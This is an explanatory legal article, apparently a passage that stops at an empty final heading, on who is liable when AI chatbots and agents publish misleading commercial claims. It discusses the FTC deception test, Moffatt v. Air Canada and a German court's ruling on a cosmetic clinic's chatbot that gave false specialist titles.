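# Liability for misleading commercial content written and published by AI agents

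## The parties involved and the basic law of misleading trade

The law of misleading trade determines who is liable, and how, when a shop's advert, price tag or sales talk misleads its customers. The same law applies when software writes the commercial content, meaning any statement that serves to promote or sell something, such as a listing, price, advert, review or chatbot reply. Businesses have begun to leave this work to AI agents, software that runs on an AI model and carries out tasks without a person approving each step. Several firms may have contributed to the result, and courts and regulators have only started to decide which of them is responsible. Most of their decisions so far concern chatbots and writing tools that did less on their own than a full agent does, so applying those decisions to agents means arguing by analogy.

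In July 2025 Tasmania Tours, the website of a small Australian travel company, published an article on the island's best hot springs. It recommended Weldborough Hot Springs, a "tranquil haven" in the forests of the northeast. Weldborough is a remote former mining village with a cold river and no hot springs. An AI model had hallucinated them, meaning that it produced a false statement as if it were fact. The owner of the village hotel told CNN that the first calls came in September and that she was soon getting about five a day, with two or three people turning up at the hotel (Ralphs, 2026, *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*). *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026) reports that a party of 24 drivers from the mainland made a detour to look for the springs.

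The company's owner said that he had outsourced the marketing to a third party, which used AI. He said he normally reviewed each post, but some went public by mistake while he was abroad. The case is therefore more one of failed human review than of a fully autonomous agent. The software's developer remains unknown. The AI Incident Database's entry *Tasmania Tours* lists the tour operator and an "unknown" marketing provider as the users of the system, and names no developer.

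Neither news report mentions any step by an authority, and none has come to light since, though section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces that section, including against travel sellers. Bird & Bird's *Cleared for Penalties* describes how the ACCC sued the online travel agency Webjet in November 2024, after a customer complained that a fare advertised "from $18" came to nearly three times as much with fees. The Federal Court ordered Webjet to pay 9 million Australian dollars, as Jary recounts in *What retailers can learn from Webjet's $9 million penalty*. The most likely reason for the difference is that Webjet's customers paid the hidden fees to Webjet, whereas the people who drove to Weldborough lost only some time and petrol, and may never have bought anything from Tasmania Tours.

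### From the model to the buyer

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes most AI agents as a core model, a layer of tools that lets the model act, and a memory of past interactions. Different firms often supply these parts. The first firm in the chain is the model provider, which trains the general AI model and sets the terms on which others may use it. It can measure how often the model invents facts in general, but it cannot tell whether a particular coat is wool.

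The tool developer builds the product that a business uses, such as a listing writer, a repricing program or a chatbot. It writes the standing instructions and decides which data the model receives. It also decides whether the software waits for a person's approval before publishing or acts alone once configured, a choice that Frankfurt Kurnit regards as very important for liability. A developer that collects complaints from all its customers can spot a recurring error that any single customer would take for bad luck.

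The deployer is the business that uses the AI system in its own trade. It chooses the tool, sets its goal and supplies the product data. It is also the party best placed to tell whether a given claim is true, because it has or can get the supplier's documents and its own sales records, though a deployer with ten thousand listings may never check. This role can be split when an outside agency is involved. In Tasmania, the agency used the AI, while the tour company owned the site and stood to gain the bookings.

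Many deployers sell through a marketplace, a site where many sellers list goods. "Platform" is a broader term that also covers social networks that carry adverts. The marketplace designs the listing form, ranks the results and can take a listing down. It sees complaints, returns and the prices that sellers have charged on its own site, but it seldom has documents about the goods. The buyer sees only the page and usually cannot tell that software wrote it or whose software it was.

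The firms that could make the model or the tool less prone to invention therefore cannot check individual claims, and the firm that could do so did not write them. Vendors and deployers try to allocate liability between themselves by contract. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Frankfurt Kurnit's lawyers, who point out that such terms do not bind consumers or regulators.

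This invented example involves all five parties. A small British seller offers an electric kettle on a large marketplace. It subscribes to a software firm's listing tool, which runs on an AI company's model. The tool's agent writes and publishes the kettle's listing without anyone at the seller reading it first. The listing includes the claims "BPA-free" and "was £60, now £30". BPA, or bisphenol A, is a chemical found in some plastics, and some shoppers avoid it for health reasons. Both claims are false, because the kettle's plastic contains BPA and the seller has never charged £60 for it. Nobody told the agent to make either claim. A customer reads the listing and buys the kettle for £30.

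### The American test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in American commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, enforces it. Section 5 does not define "deceptive", so in a policy statement to Congress, the FTC (1983) derived a test from decided cases. The agency still uses this test and restated it in an overview of its powers (FTC, 2025).

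First, the business must have said, left out or done something that would probably mislead people. The FTC need not show that the advert misled anyone. An omission counts when the missing information would have kept the rest of the advert from misleading. The agency judges the advert as a whole, so a false headline may still be deceptive even if the text below it or the fine print is accurate. A seller may also have broken the law if a deceptive claim attracted the buyer, even if the seller told the truth before the sale.

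The claim must also be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. In an example the FTC took from an older case, a baker who sells "Danish pastry" does not deceive anyone, even though a few people may believe that it all comes from Denmark. If an advert targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. If reasonable people could read a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The test does not cover obvious exaggeration that nobody takes seriously.

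Finally, the claim must be material, which means likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, as are claims that significantly involve health or safety and, generally, claims about a product's central characteristics, such as its cost. The presumption about express claims is harder to justify for AI-written text. The FTC based it on a Supreme Court remark that a business's willingness to promote its goods reflects a belief that consumers care about the advertising. That belief is hard to infer if an agent wrote the claim and nobody at the business chose it. The presumptions about health, safety and cost do not have this weakness, because they depend on the subject of the claim and not on anyone's reasons for making it.

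The Tasmanian article would likely have counted as misleading under these standards, because it made an express claim that a reader had no reason to doubt. The company's best argument would have been that the claim was not material, since the company sold tours and readers could look for the springs without booking one.

Intent to deceive is not part of the test. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Federal Trade Commission v. Freecom Communications, Inc*, Judge Baldock (2005) explained that Section 5 exists mainly to protect the public, not to punish the wrongdoer, so the test is the likely effect on the mind of an ordinary consumer. The defendants had sold small sweet-vending machines to people who wanted a business at home, and had promised an average income of about $80 a month from each machine. An independent operator averaged $18 per machine, and the defendants' own market surveyor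 put the figure in the low thirties. Baldock added that the FTC need not prove that consumers relied on the claim or suffered injury to establish a violation, because that requirement would prevent it from ever stepping in early. The appeal was about legal fees, and the judges had to decide only whether the FTC's case had any basis in law or fact, so Baldock's reasoning is not a finding of liability. On intent, however, it follows appeals court rulings that go back to 1976.

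Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, attacked most of an FTC draft on the accuracy of AI systems, but agreed that AI products are not exempt from Section 5 and that a company's motive is irrelevant to deception. He also welcomed a footnote that distinguished hallucinations caused by technical limits from outputs that a developer steers on purpose. That footnote concerns what AI companies lead people to expect of their own systems. It does not appear to protect a shop whose listing contains a hallucination, because the test for deception does not depend on who or what wrote the words.

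### Kinds of liability, claim and remedy

Direct liability is responsibility for a statement that the law treats as one's own, and secondary liability is responsibility for helping or enabling someone else's unlawful statement. An Australian judgment of April 2024, which appears in LexisNexis' *Latest Consumer Law Updates in Australia for 2024* (2024), involved both. The Federal Court found that the company behind the DG Institute had made false or misleading representations, which is direct liability, and that its sole director was "knowingly concerned" in them, which is secondary liability. American law treats individuals a little differently. According to Baldock, the FTC can get an injunction against a person behind a deceptive company by showing that the person took part in the practice or had authority to control it, but to get money it must also show that the person knew or should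 have known of the misrepresentations. A knowledge requirement may matter a great deal for firms further up the AI chain, since a model provider rarely knows of any one false listing. The American doctrine of means and instrumentalities offers a way around this problem, because it treats a firm that gives others the means to deceive as breaking the law itself.

A regulator can sue over misleading content on behalf of the public, as can customers and competitors on their own behalf. *Statutory Authority and Laws Enforced*, a legal reference text, describes the FTC Act as a purely civil statute that private litigants cannot enforce, so a misled American buyer needs another legal basis for a claim. Frankfurt Kurnit lists the likely ones for harm by AI agents: consumer protection and false advertising claims, breach of contract, and torts such as negligence, fraud and misrepresentation. A buyer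 who sues for misrepresentation generally has to prove that she relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result, which the FTC does not have to prove. Few people would sue over a £30 kettle. Competitors have a stronger motive because they lose sales when a rival makes false claims, and some legal systems rely heavily on them for enforcement. German unfair-practices law, for example, allows competitors and consumer associations to go to court themselves.

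An order to stop governs future conduct, a fine punishes past conduct, and damages compensate the person who suffered the loss. The FTC usually responds to a first deceptive advert with an order. It can normally fine an advertiser only for breaking a specific FTC rule or an existing order, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744?* explains. The fine can be up to $53,088 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. That 2025 figure still applies because *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, from the White House budget office (OMB), cancelled the yearly increase. An advert can be deceptive whatever the firm knew, but to fine a firm for breaking a trade rule, the FTC must show that the firm knew the practice was unlawful or that the circumstances implied it knew. Repayment to customers has also become harder to win. In 2005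 the FTC could ask for it together with an injunction, but the Supreme Court ended that in 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. Unless the seller broke a specific rule, the FTC must now first win its own administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This is hard to prove when nobody at the seller read the statement. In other countries, remedies can be combined. In 2024 the Australian retailer Koala Living paid a penalty, promised the ACCC to stop making misleading statements and agreed to compensate customers with 20 per cent of the purchase price, according to Mallesons' *Flighty fees and faulty claims*.

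Hosting immunity shields online services from liability for content that others supply. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act and the European Union's hosting rules both provide it, but on different terms.

Software cannot be a defendant, because legal duties apply to persons. The FTC describes its powers as covering "any person, partnership, or corporation", and the statute's definition of a corporation covers companies, trusts and associations that carry on business for profit. A program is none of these, has no assets from which to pay a fine or damages, and cannot be held in contempt for breaching an order. The word "agent" can mislead, because in law an agent is someone who acts for another, the principal, who may be liable for what the agent does. PYMNTS reports that the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit thinks courts are unlikely to treat an AI system as an independent legal actor,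 and will ask whether the company or individual that deployed it authorised its conduct. That is a forecast, but an American case about hiring software is consistent with it. A court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a software company, on the theory that its screening tool had functioned as an agent of the employers who used it. Although this theory treated the tool as the agent, the party facing liability was Workday.

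## Air Canada's chatbot and the discount it promised

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over a few hundred dollars that lawyers still cite, Air Canada came close to arguing that software could be responsible for its own mistakes. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada, decided the case.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to look for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot there about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people who travel because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the lower rate if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another Air Canada page with the opposite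 rule, that the airline would not consider requests after travel was complete.

Moffatt booked the outward flight that day for 794.98 Canadian dollars, and five days later booked the flight home for $845.38. They had also telephoned the airline, where an employee put the bereavement fare at about $380 each way. No evidence showed whether the employee mentioned applying for it afterwards. Moffatt applied for the reduction on 17 November, the day before the flight home, and wrote to the airline about it over the winter. In February 2023 they sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", pointed to the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not pay, and Moffatt claimed $880.

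### The five elements

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the complaint as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. This is a tort (a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract) that covers careless statements that harm people who rely on them. Under a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada, Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its representation was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the representation negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss.

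Rivers based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer. Wong notes in *Chatbots duty of care* that Rivers cited no authority for this. Rivers did not separately find that the chatbot's reply was untrue, but little remained to decide, since the airline's own page contradicted the reply and the airline had conceded the "misleading words".

Negligence is the weakest step in the ruling. Air Canada had to take reasonable care that its representations were accurate and not misleading, and Rivers found that it had not. Yet he had no evidence of how the chatbot was built, tested or checked. His reasons were that the airline had not explained why customers should trust its other page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to compare the two. Those reasons support the view that Moffatt behaved sensibly, but they do not identify anything Air Canada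 did carelessly. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, called the lack of information on this point unfortunate. Carelessness could be inferred, because a firm that publishes two contradictory versions of its own refund rule, one click apart, has probably not compared them, but Rivers did not spell out that inference.

He dealt with reliance and loss more fully. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute had they known they would pay full fare. He thought their conduct supported this, since they had asked about the discount and then pursued the refund diligently.

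### The chatbot as its own master, and the page with the right rule

Rivers recorded that Air Canada had argued it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and had not explained why. He wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He answered that a chatbot, interactive or not, is just a part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline is responsible for everything on the site, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. CBS News wrongly attributed Rivers's "separate legal entity" wording to the airline.

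The airline's phrase probably comes from its standard terms for flights within Canada. Air Canada's *Domestic Tariff* (2024) provides that no "agent, servant or representative" has authority to alter or waive the contract. That issue of the tariff is later than Moffatt's booking, but its revision table dates the rule to June 2020. If the airline meant this rule, its argument was less strange than the headlines suggested, because a chatbot, like a check-in clerk, cannot rewrite the contract. The argument still would not have defeated the claim, because Moffatt only had to show that a careless statement had led them to spend money, not that the chatbot had changed the contract.

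Rivers did not reach that issue, because Air Canada described its tariff to him without producing the text. He held that a "sophisticated litigant" should know better, and that the airline had not proved any contractual defence. The text would have helped the airline on one point, because under a rule dating from 2018, Air Canada must sell bereavement tickets before travel, and the customer must supply proof of the death before the airline issues them.

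The airline's other main defence was that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why the page titled "Bereavement travel" was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should double-check one part of its website against another. He did not record whether Moffatt opened the link, or discuss the strongest version of the airline's argument, which is that the link was in the chatbot's reply itself. The result still seems right. People expect a link to offer further detail, and nothing about this one warned Moffatt that the sentences around it were wrong. Thompson, in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, concluded that a link to the actual policy does not make up for an inaccurate summary of it. The FTC takes a similar view of accurate fine print beneath a false headline.

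### What one misled customer was owed

Damages for misrepresentation aim to put the customer in the position they would have been in without it. Rivers measured Moffatt's loss as the price paid minus the market value at the time of sale, and used the bereavement fare as the market value. Air Canada was best placed to know that fare but offered no figure, so Rivers accepted the $380 from Moffatt's telephone call. Moffatt had treated $380 as the full price of each flight, but Rivers held that taxes and airport charges were extra, which reduced the loss.

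His arithmetic contains two slips of ten dollars, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. The amounts below, in Canadian dollars, are the ones he listed.

| | Fare | Fixed charges | Tax | Correct sum | Sum in the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver to Toronto, as paid | 695.00 | 62.12 | 37.86 | 794.98 | 794.98 |
| Toronto to Vancouver, as paid | 681.00 | 67.12 | 97.26 | 845.38 | 845.38 |
| **Total paid** | | | | **1,640.36** | **1,630.36** |
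| Vancouver to Toronto, bereavement | 380.00 | 62.12 | 22.11 | 464.23 | 474.23 |
| Toronto to Vancouver, bereavement | 380.00 | 67.12 | 58.13 | 505.25 | 505.25 |
| **Total at bereavement fares** | | | | **969.48** | **979.48** |
| **Damages** | | | | **670.88** | **650.88** |

Rivers mistakenly changed the result of Moffatt's subtraction from $880.36 to $870.36. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. He refused to deduct a $200 coupon that the airline said it had provided as a goodwill gesture, because there was no evidence that Moffatt had accepted it.

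The measure of loss is less obvious than the ruling suggests. Someone who would not have flown at the full fare would have stayed at home if told the truth, paying nothing but missing the funeral. The award makes more sense if a correct answer would have led Moffatt to buy bereavement tickets before travelling, as the tariff allowed. Their loss would then be the difference between the two fares.

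The same formula would produce little or no compensation for many misleading listings. If the invented kettle from the previous section is worth the £30 its buyer paid, she has lost nothing by this measure, even though the claim that it used to cost £60 was false. Moffatt's case was unusual because anyone could look up how much money the false statement was worth.

### How far the ruling reaches

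The tribunal's rulings do not bind other courts. It hears claims of up to $5,000 (McKeen, 2024, *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*). Rivers decided this one on written submissions, and an employee represented the airline. In *Re*, an email to fellow legal scholars, Daly (2024) explained that the tribunal generally excludes lawyers and that nobody knew whether the employee had legal training. Steve Hedley, who had started the email discussion, called the ruling a "low-level decision" and its analysis rather superficial.

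Air Canada's chatbot was probably not AI in the current sense. An airline spokesperson said it dated from before generative AI became available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. Most likely, somebody wrote or approved the false promise and got the rule wrong, so it was probably not a hallucination. CMS's *UKJT consultation* describes a draft statement on English law that reserves the term AI for technology with an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning and little user control over the result. A chatbot that gives prepared answers would not meet that definition.

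Sookman first called the case a milestone. After the spokesperson's remark, he concluded that, if that remark was accurate, the ruling merely affirmed long-standing law on programmed computers. In 1972, for example, an American appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal made by its computer, because a computer operates only on the information and directions its programmers give it. That reasoning applies poorly to a generative model, because nobody programs its individual sentences.

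Rivers's reasoning does not have this problem. He held Air Canada responsible because the words were on its website, without knowing anything about how the software had produced them. Kelvin Low, writing in the discussion that Daly joined, thought this "must be correct" for any technology, "deterministic or stochastic" (with fixed or partly random output). So the part of the ruling that attributes the chatbot's words to the business applies fairly well to AI, though only by analogy.

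This basis for liability needs some adjustment for agents, which may publish on a marketplace or email a buyer, outside any site the seller owns. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, has proposed a wider basis. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce thinks a business is more likely to be liable if it presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf, adopts the output, or publishes it without adequate oversight. A seller whose agent writes its listings would usually meet at least one of these conditions. The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* points out that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

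### What a more careful deployer could have argued

Even if the chatbot's words count as the deployer's own, the customer still has to prove that the deployer was careless. Sookman suggests that Air Canada could have explained how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent. The UKJT similarly takes the view that the negligence may lie less in the output than in human decisions about design, testing and deployment. If the airline had tried several hundred refund questions, compared the answers with its policy pages and read the complaints, and the chatbot had still given one wrong answer, Moffatt might have lost, even though the answer misled them just as badly. Under the American test for deception, by contrast, a firm that makes a claim likely to mislead cannot defend itself by showing that it took care.

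Evidence of testing can also help the customer, for example if a firm launched its chatbot after tests showed that one refund answer in fifty was wrong. A seller whose agent publishes listings unread will find it even harder to defend itself, because the seller chose to deploy the agent without human review. The UKJT accepts that a developer or deployer may escape liability for an AI system's autonomous acts if acts of that kind were unforeseeable. But hallucinations are so well known that a false statement about a refund or a product will rarely count as unforeseeable.

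Air Canada apparently did not rely on a disclaimer. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* advises businesses to tell users that a chatbot is AI-powered and may be inaccurate, and Sookman asked in National Magazine whether it is reasonable for customers to rely on AI when they know it can be unreliable. A specific warning beside the answer, such as "check the fare rules before you book", might have defeated Moffatt's claim. A general warning seems much weaker, because a company that puts a chatbot on its site to answer questions about its own refunds can hardly call it unreasonable to believe the answers. Wong similarly argues that it would be odd if a general disclaimer eliminated the duty of a human adviser who gives detailed legal or medical advice for a fee.

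The link might have served the airline better as a reason to reduce the damages than as a complete defence. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* notes that the UKJT's final statement gives more attention to contributory negligence, which lowers an award when claimants are partly to blame for their loss. Freshfields adds that such a reduction is most likely in disputes between businesses, so a bereaved passenger's award would probably have been reduced only a little. The airline could also have submitted its tariff as evidence, though Low doubted that the kind of term it seemed to have in mind would survive scrutiny if used against a consumer.

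A deployer could also try to recover its losses from the tool's developer. Lawyers who spoke to National Magazine thought that Air Canada might have brought in a supplier as a third party if the chatbot had been a defective AI product. The supplier would then have blamed the way the airline trained it. Canadian courts had not yet decided whether such a developer owes any duty to a customer who never bought its product. Litigating that question would not have been worth the legal fees for a claim as small as Moffatt's.

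Wong thought *Moffatt* appeared to be the only authority directly on point, and *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount*, published in New Law Journal in May 2026, still used it as its example. Two months later Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said that few cases on liability for AI had yet reached the courts. Those that have include a judgment from Hamm about a German clinic's chatbot and false medical titles, and a Chinese judgment about a chatbot that promised a user compensation.

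## A German clinic's chatbot and false medical titles

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, an appeals court in western Germany, gave judgment on 12 May 2026. The chatbot in the case could make things up, which Air Canada's probably could not. The company behind it argued openly that the software acted on its own, whereas the tribunal in *Moffatt* had to infer that defence from a vague phrase.

The defendant, Aesthetify GmbH, is a company in Recklinghausen that offers minimally invasive cosmetic treatments. Its two managing directors work there as doctors and call themselves "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick" in public. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) mentions that they also star in a reality show. The claimant was Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, which has published the judgment. BRANDI's *Vorher-Nachher-Bilder bei medizinischen Beauty-Eingriffen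 unzulässig* (2025), a press release from the association's lawyers, reports that the association won a case against the same company in July 2025 at the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, over before-and-after pictures of noses and chins.

The case concerned a chatbot's use of the title *Facharzt*, or specialist. A doctor may use it only after completing recognised further training in a field and passing an examination. Neither director had done so. On 3 April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot on the clinic's website whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes, and added that they had the necessary knowledge and experience. Asked which specialist title they held, it replied that both were specialists in aesthetic medicine. Asked simply whether they were specialists, it said they were specialists in aesthetic treatments. Only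 the first of these three titles exists in Germany. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

A week later the association sent Aesthetify a warning letter, the usual first step in a German dispute over unfair competition. The association asked the company to sign an undertaking to stop, with a penalty for any breach, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the letter. The company switched the chatbot off at once. It then had the prompt changed so that the chatbot would answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word "Facharzt", and had a filter added to remove that word from its output. On 23 April the company admitted that the answers were false and called them a "regrettable technical oversight". But it neither signed nor paid, and the association sued after a second deadline passed in May.

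### The rule on misleading commercial acts

Section 5 of the German Act against Unfair Competition prohibits misleading commercial acts that are likely to lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Deceptive information about the qualifications or status of a business makes a commercial act misleading. As with the American test for deception, nobody has to show that a particular customer believed the claim or lost money. The rule implements the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, whose definition of a commercial practice covers any act, omission, course of conduct or representation, including advertising and marketing.

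The association could sue because it is on an official list of consumer bodies. Such suits have started in the higher regional courts since October 2023, so an appeals-level court heard this one first.

There was little doubt that the answers were misleading. The judges concluded that an average person considering cosmetic treatment would expect a "Facharzt" to have completed recognised training and passed an examination. The Federal Court of Justice had interpreted the word the same way in a 2021 case about orthodontics. German courts are also strict about medical titles when no software is involved. Eibl and Schulenburg, writing in the journal of a German medical chamber, conclude from two other appeals court rulings that doctors must meet strict standards in how they present their qualifications. Aesthetify would have had very little to argue if an employee of the clinic had typed the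 same three sentences, because its case rested on the claim that the sentences were not its own.

### Autonomy, the black box and the contract generator

German law defines a commercial act as the "conduct" of a person in connection with the sale of goods or services. Aesthetify argued that its chatbot worked autonomously, on the basis of statistical probabilities, with no human decision behind any single answer. It also argued that nobody could trace the cause of the false answers, which might have been the wording of the questions, faulty training data, missing safeguards or a combination. The association replied that it had no knowledge of how the chatbot worked. The judges did not decide the technical facts, because they considered that the defence failed even if the company's account was entirely true.

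The Hamm judges relied first on a 2021 ruling of the Federal Court of Justice about a program that generated contracts. The program used a user's entries to assemble a document from stored blocks of text, with no employee involved. That court still treated producing the document as an act of the company behind the program. The Hamm judges concluded that conduct can be automated. In their view, it is enough that people decided to put the program into service in a particular form. Aesthetify and its IT contractor had made that decision about the chatbot. The judges also rejected the black-box argument on this basis, because nobody had made a separate decision about each contract either.

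The comparison is imperfect. The 2021 case arose under the Legal Services Act, which governs who may give legal advice, so applying it to advertising already extended it. More importantly, people had written the generator's blocks of text in advance. The company behind it could have read every block before launch, whereas nobody could have read every sentence that Aesthetify's chatbot might produce. The judges acknowledged that the two programs might differ in this way, but answered that the generator had also handled each request without human help and that the chatbot had also drawn on material given to it. The second answer is rather weak, because the chatbot's material did not contain the false titles.

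The judges' argument from control is better. Aesthetify ran the chatbot on its own site and had a decisive influence on how it communicated with the public. After the association complained, the company easily had the chatbot reprogrammed to stop giving false answers about the directors' titles, which the judges took as proof of that influence. They reasoned that a business that can set such limits controls the software enough for it to count as a technical means of communicating with customers. They adopted a general test from the legal commentaries, under which an AI system's statements are commercial acts of its operator because the operator sets the system going and has sufficient influence over it.

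Using Aesthetify's prompt repair as evidence against it may seem unfair, but a deployer gains nothing by leaving a fault in place, because every further false answer is a new infringement and the power to switch a chatbot off is also evidence of control. The more serious difficulty is that the repair showed only that Aesthetify could block one word after somebody had pointed out the problem. (Presumably the filter also kept the chatbot from naming the real specialists whom the clinic had advertised.) It did not show that the company could have predicted these answers, let alone the next false statement on another subject. This limited control is enough for an injunction, which only requires the company to prevent a known falsehood from now on, but it is a much weaker reason to make anyone pay for the first mistake.

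### The outside developer and the correct website text

Aesthetify also argued, unsuccessfully, that another firm, Curia Consulting GmbH, had developed, configured and trained the chatbot. Under section 8(2) of the Act against Unfair Competition, if an employee or contractor of a business commits an infringement in the course of its work, the claim for an injunction can also be brought against the owner of the business. The rule predates AI and prevents firms from avoiding liability by blaming the advertising agencies and sales staff they hire. The judges applied it to the contractor that had programmed and deployed the chatbot, so Aesthetify had to answer for whatever the contractor should have foreseen.

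The association sued only Aesthetify, and the judges did not decide whether Curia Consulting would also have been liable. They also did not consider whether the clinic could recover its costs from the developer, which would depend on their contract.

The company also argued that the developer had used only the clinic's own website text and frequently asked questions, which both sides agreed contained nothing false about the directors' qualifications. The judges did not answer this argument separately when they discussed whose conduct the chatbot's answers were, but it fails under their reasoning, because if the statement is the company's own, it does not matter what material the software used. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a case summary, likewise takes the ruling to mean that correct data would not have relieved the clinic of responsibility.

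Accurate source text does not reliably prevent false claims, because a chatbot of this kind generates a probable answer and may fill in details the text omits. Aesthetify's website had at some point truthfully advertised that other doctors at the clinic were specialists in plastic surgery or dermatology. The chatbot may have extended the specialist title to the two best-known doctors on the site, although nobody established this. A listing agent using a supplier's accurate catalogue could similarly give one kettle the "BPA-free" label of the model next to it.

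### Why no fault was needed

German competition law imposes a duty of care on businesses that create a serious danger of infringements by third parties. The standard example is the operator of an online marketplace, who must take reasonable steps against unlawful offers by sellers. Aesthetify also argued that it could have breached such a duty only if the false answers had been foreseeable, and that they were not. The judges replied that the duty did not apply because a chatbot is not a third party, so the infringement was the company's own.

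The company also relied unsuccessfully on a 2013 ruling about a search engine's autocomplete function. In that case, the Federal Court of Justice held that the operator was liable for suggestions that violated a person's rights only if it had failed to carry out reasonable checks. The Hamm judges pointed out that this form of liability, which covers people who merely contribute to an infringement, no longer applies in unfair competition law.

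The association therefore had to show only that Aesthetify had committed a misleading commercial act and might do so again, not that anyone at the clinic knew of the false answers or had been careless. Article 11 of the directive likewise requires that courts or authorities be able to stop an unfair practice without proof of intention or negligence. An injunction orders a business to do what the law already required, so it matters less whether the business was to blame.

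The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even if the duty of care had been the right standard. This reasoning was not necessary for the result, but it is the most useful part of the judgment for a business that wants to know what care involves. People considering cosmetic surgery want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, partly because the media have reported on botched operations for years. Aesthetify plainly knew this, because it had advertised the specialist titles of other doctors, which it at first denied but conceded eight days before the hearing. The law also sets particularly strict standards in health care. A careful business would therefore have expected the question and realised that the chatbot might hallucinate the answer. The judges thought that Aesthetify could reasonably have fixed the chatbot before launch, since the repair had been easy.

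That last step relies partly on hindsight, because a filter for a particular word is easy to build only once one knows which word to filter. The reasoning is still persuasive in this case, because anyone testing a cosmetic clinic's chatbot would surely think early on to ask whether the doctors are specialists. A seller whose agent writes ten thousand listings has no comparably short list of obvious errors, though it could sensibly start with claims about safety, materials and former prices.

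The judges left open whether a business is liable for false statements that a user provokes with a slanted question, because they considered none of the three questions slanted or suggestive. That is debatable for the second question, which asked what title the directors held and so presupposed that they held one. But the chatbot had already introduced the false title in its first answer, and it was wrong again when the third question presupposed nothing. If courts ever adopt an exception for slanted questions, it would matter mainly for chatbots, because an agent that writes a product listing has no customer whose wording could be to blame.

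### Do customers discount what a chatbot tells them?

Aesthetify's last defence was that the false answers could not have influenced any customer's decision, so section 5 did not apply. It argued that the public knows how often AI gets things wrong, and that patients would in any case look at the doctors' profiles on the website, which were accurate.

The judges rejected the idea that people generally know they must check a chatbot's answers. Aesthetify had not shown this, and the judges were sure it was untrue. They believed that many consumers particularly trust computer-generated answers because they think machines are less likely than people to make mistakes. They added that Aesthetify would surely not have put a chatbot on its website if its potential customers distrusted chatbots' answers.

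Neither side seems to have offered a survey or an experiment, so the judges relied on general experience. Their remark about the company's motives is the weakest part of their reasoning, since a clinic might install a chatbot simply because it is cheaper than a receptionist. They also expected a business to realise that its chatbot might hallucinate, yet assumed that its customers would mostly trust it. These views are in some tension, but both may be true, because a company that commissions a chatbot has more reason to learn about its weaknesses than someone who asks it one question. The assumption about customers will become harder to defend if more of them learn from experience to doubt chatbots' answers.

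Even then, the defence would have the same weakness as a general disclaimer on Air Canada's chatbot, because the questions were about the company's own business. The judges did not separately address the accurate profiles, but the Canadian tribunal had rejected a similar argument about another page on the airline's website.

Labelling a chatbot as AI also does not stop a false answer from misleading customers. The EU AI Act has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI since 2 August 2026, but this disclosure does not tell customers that an answer is wrong. *Kennzeichnung KI-generierter Inhalte* (2026), a guide from the German fair-competition body Wettbewerbszentrale, notes that the Act's labelling duties do not settle whether AI-generated images are lawful under other rules.

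### The order against the clinic

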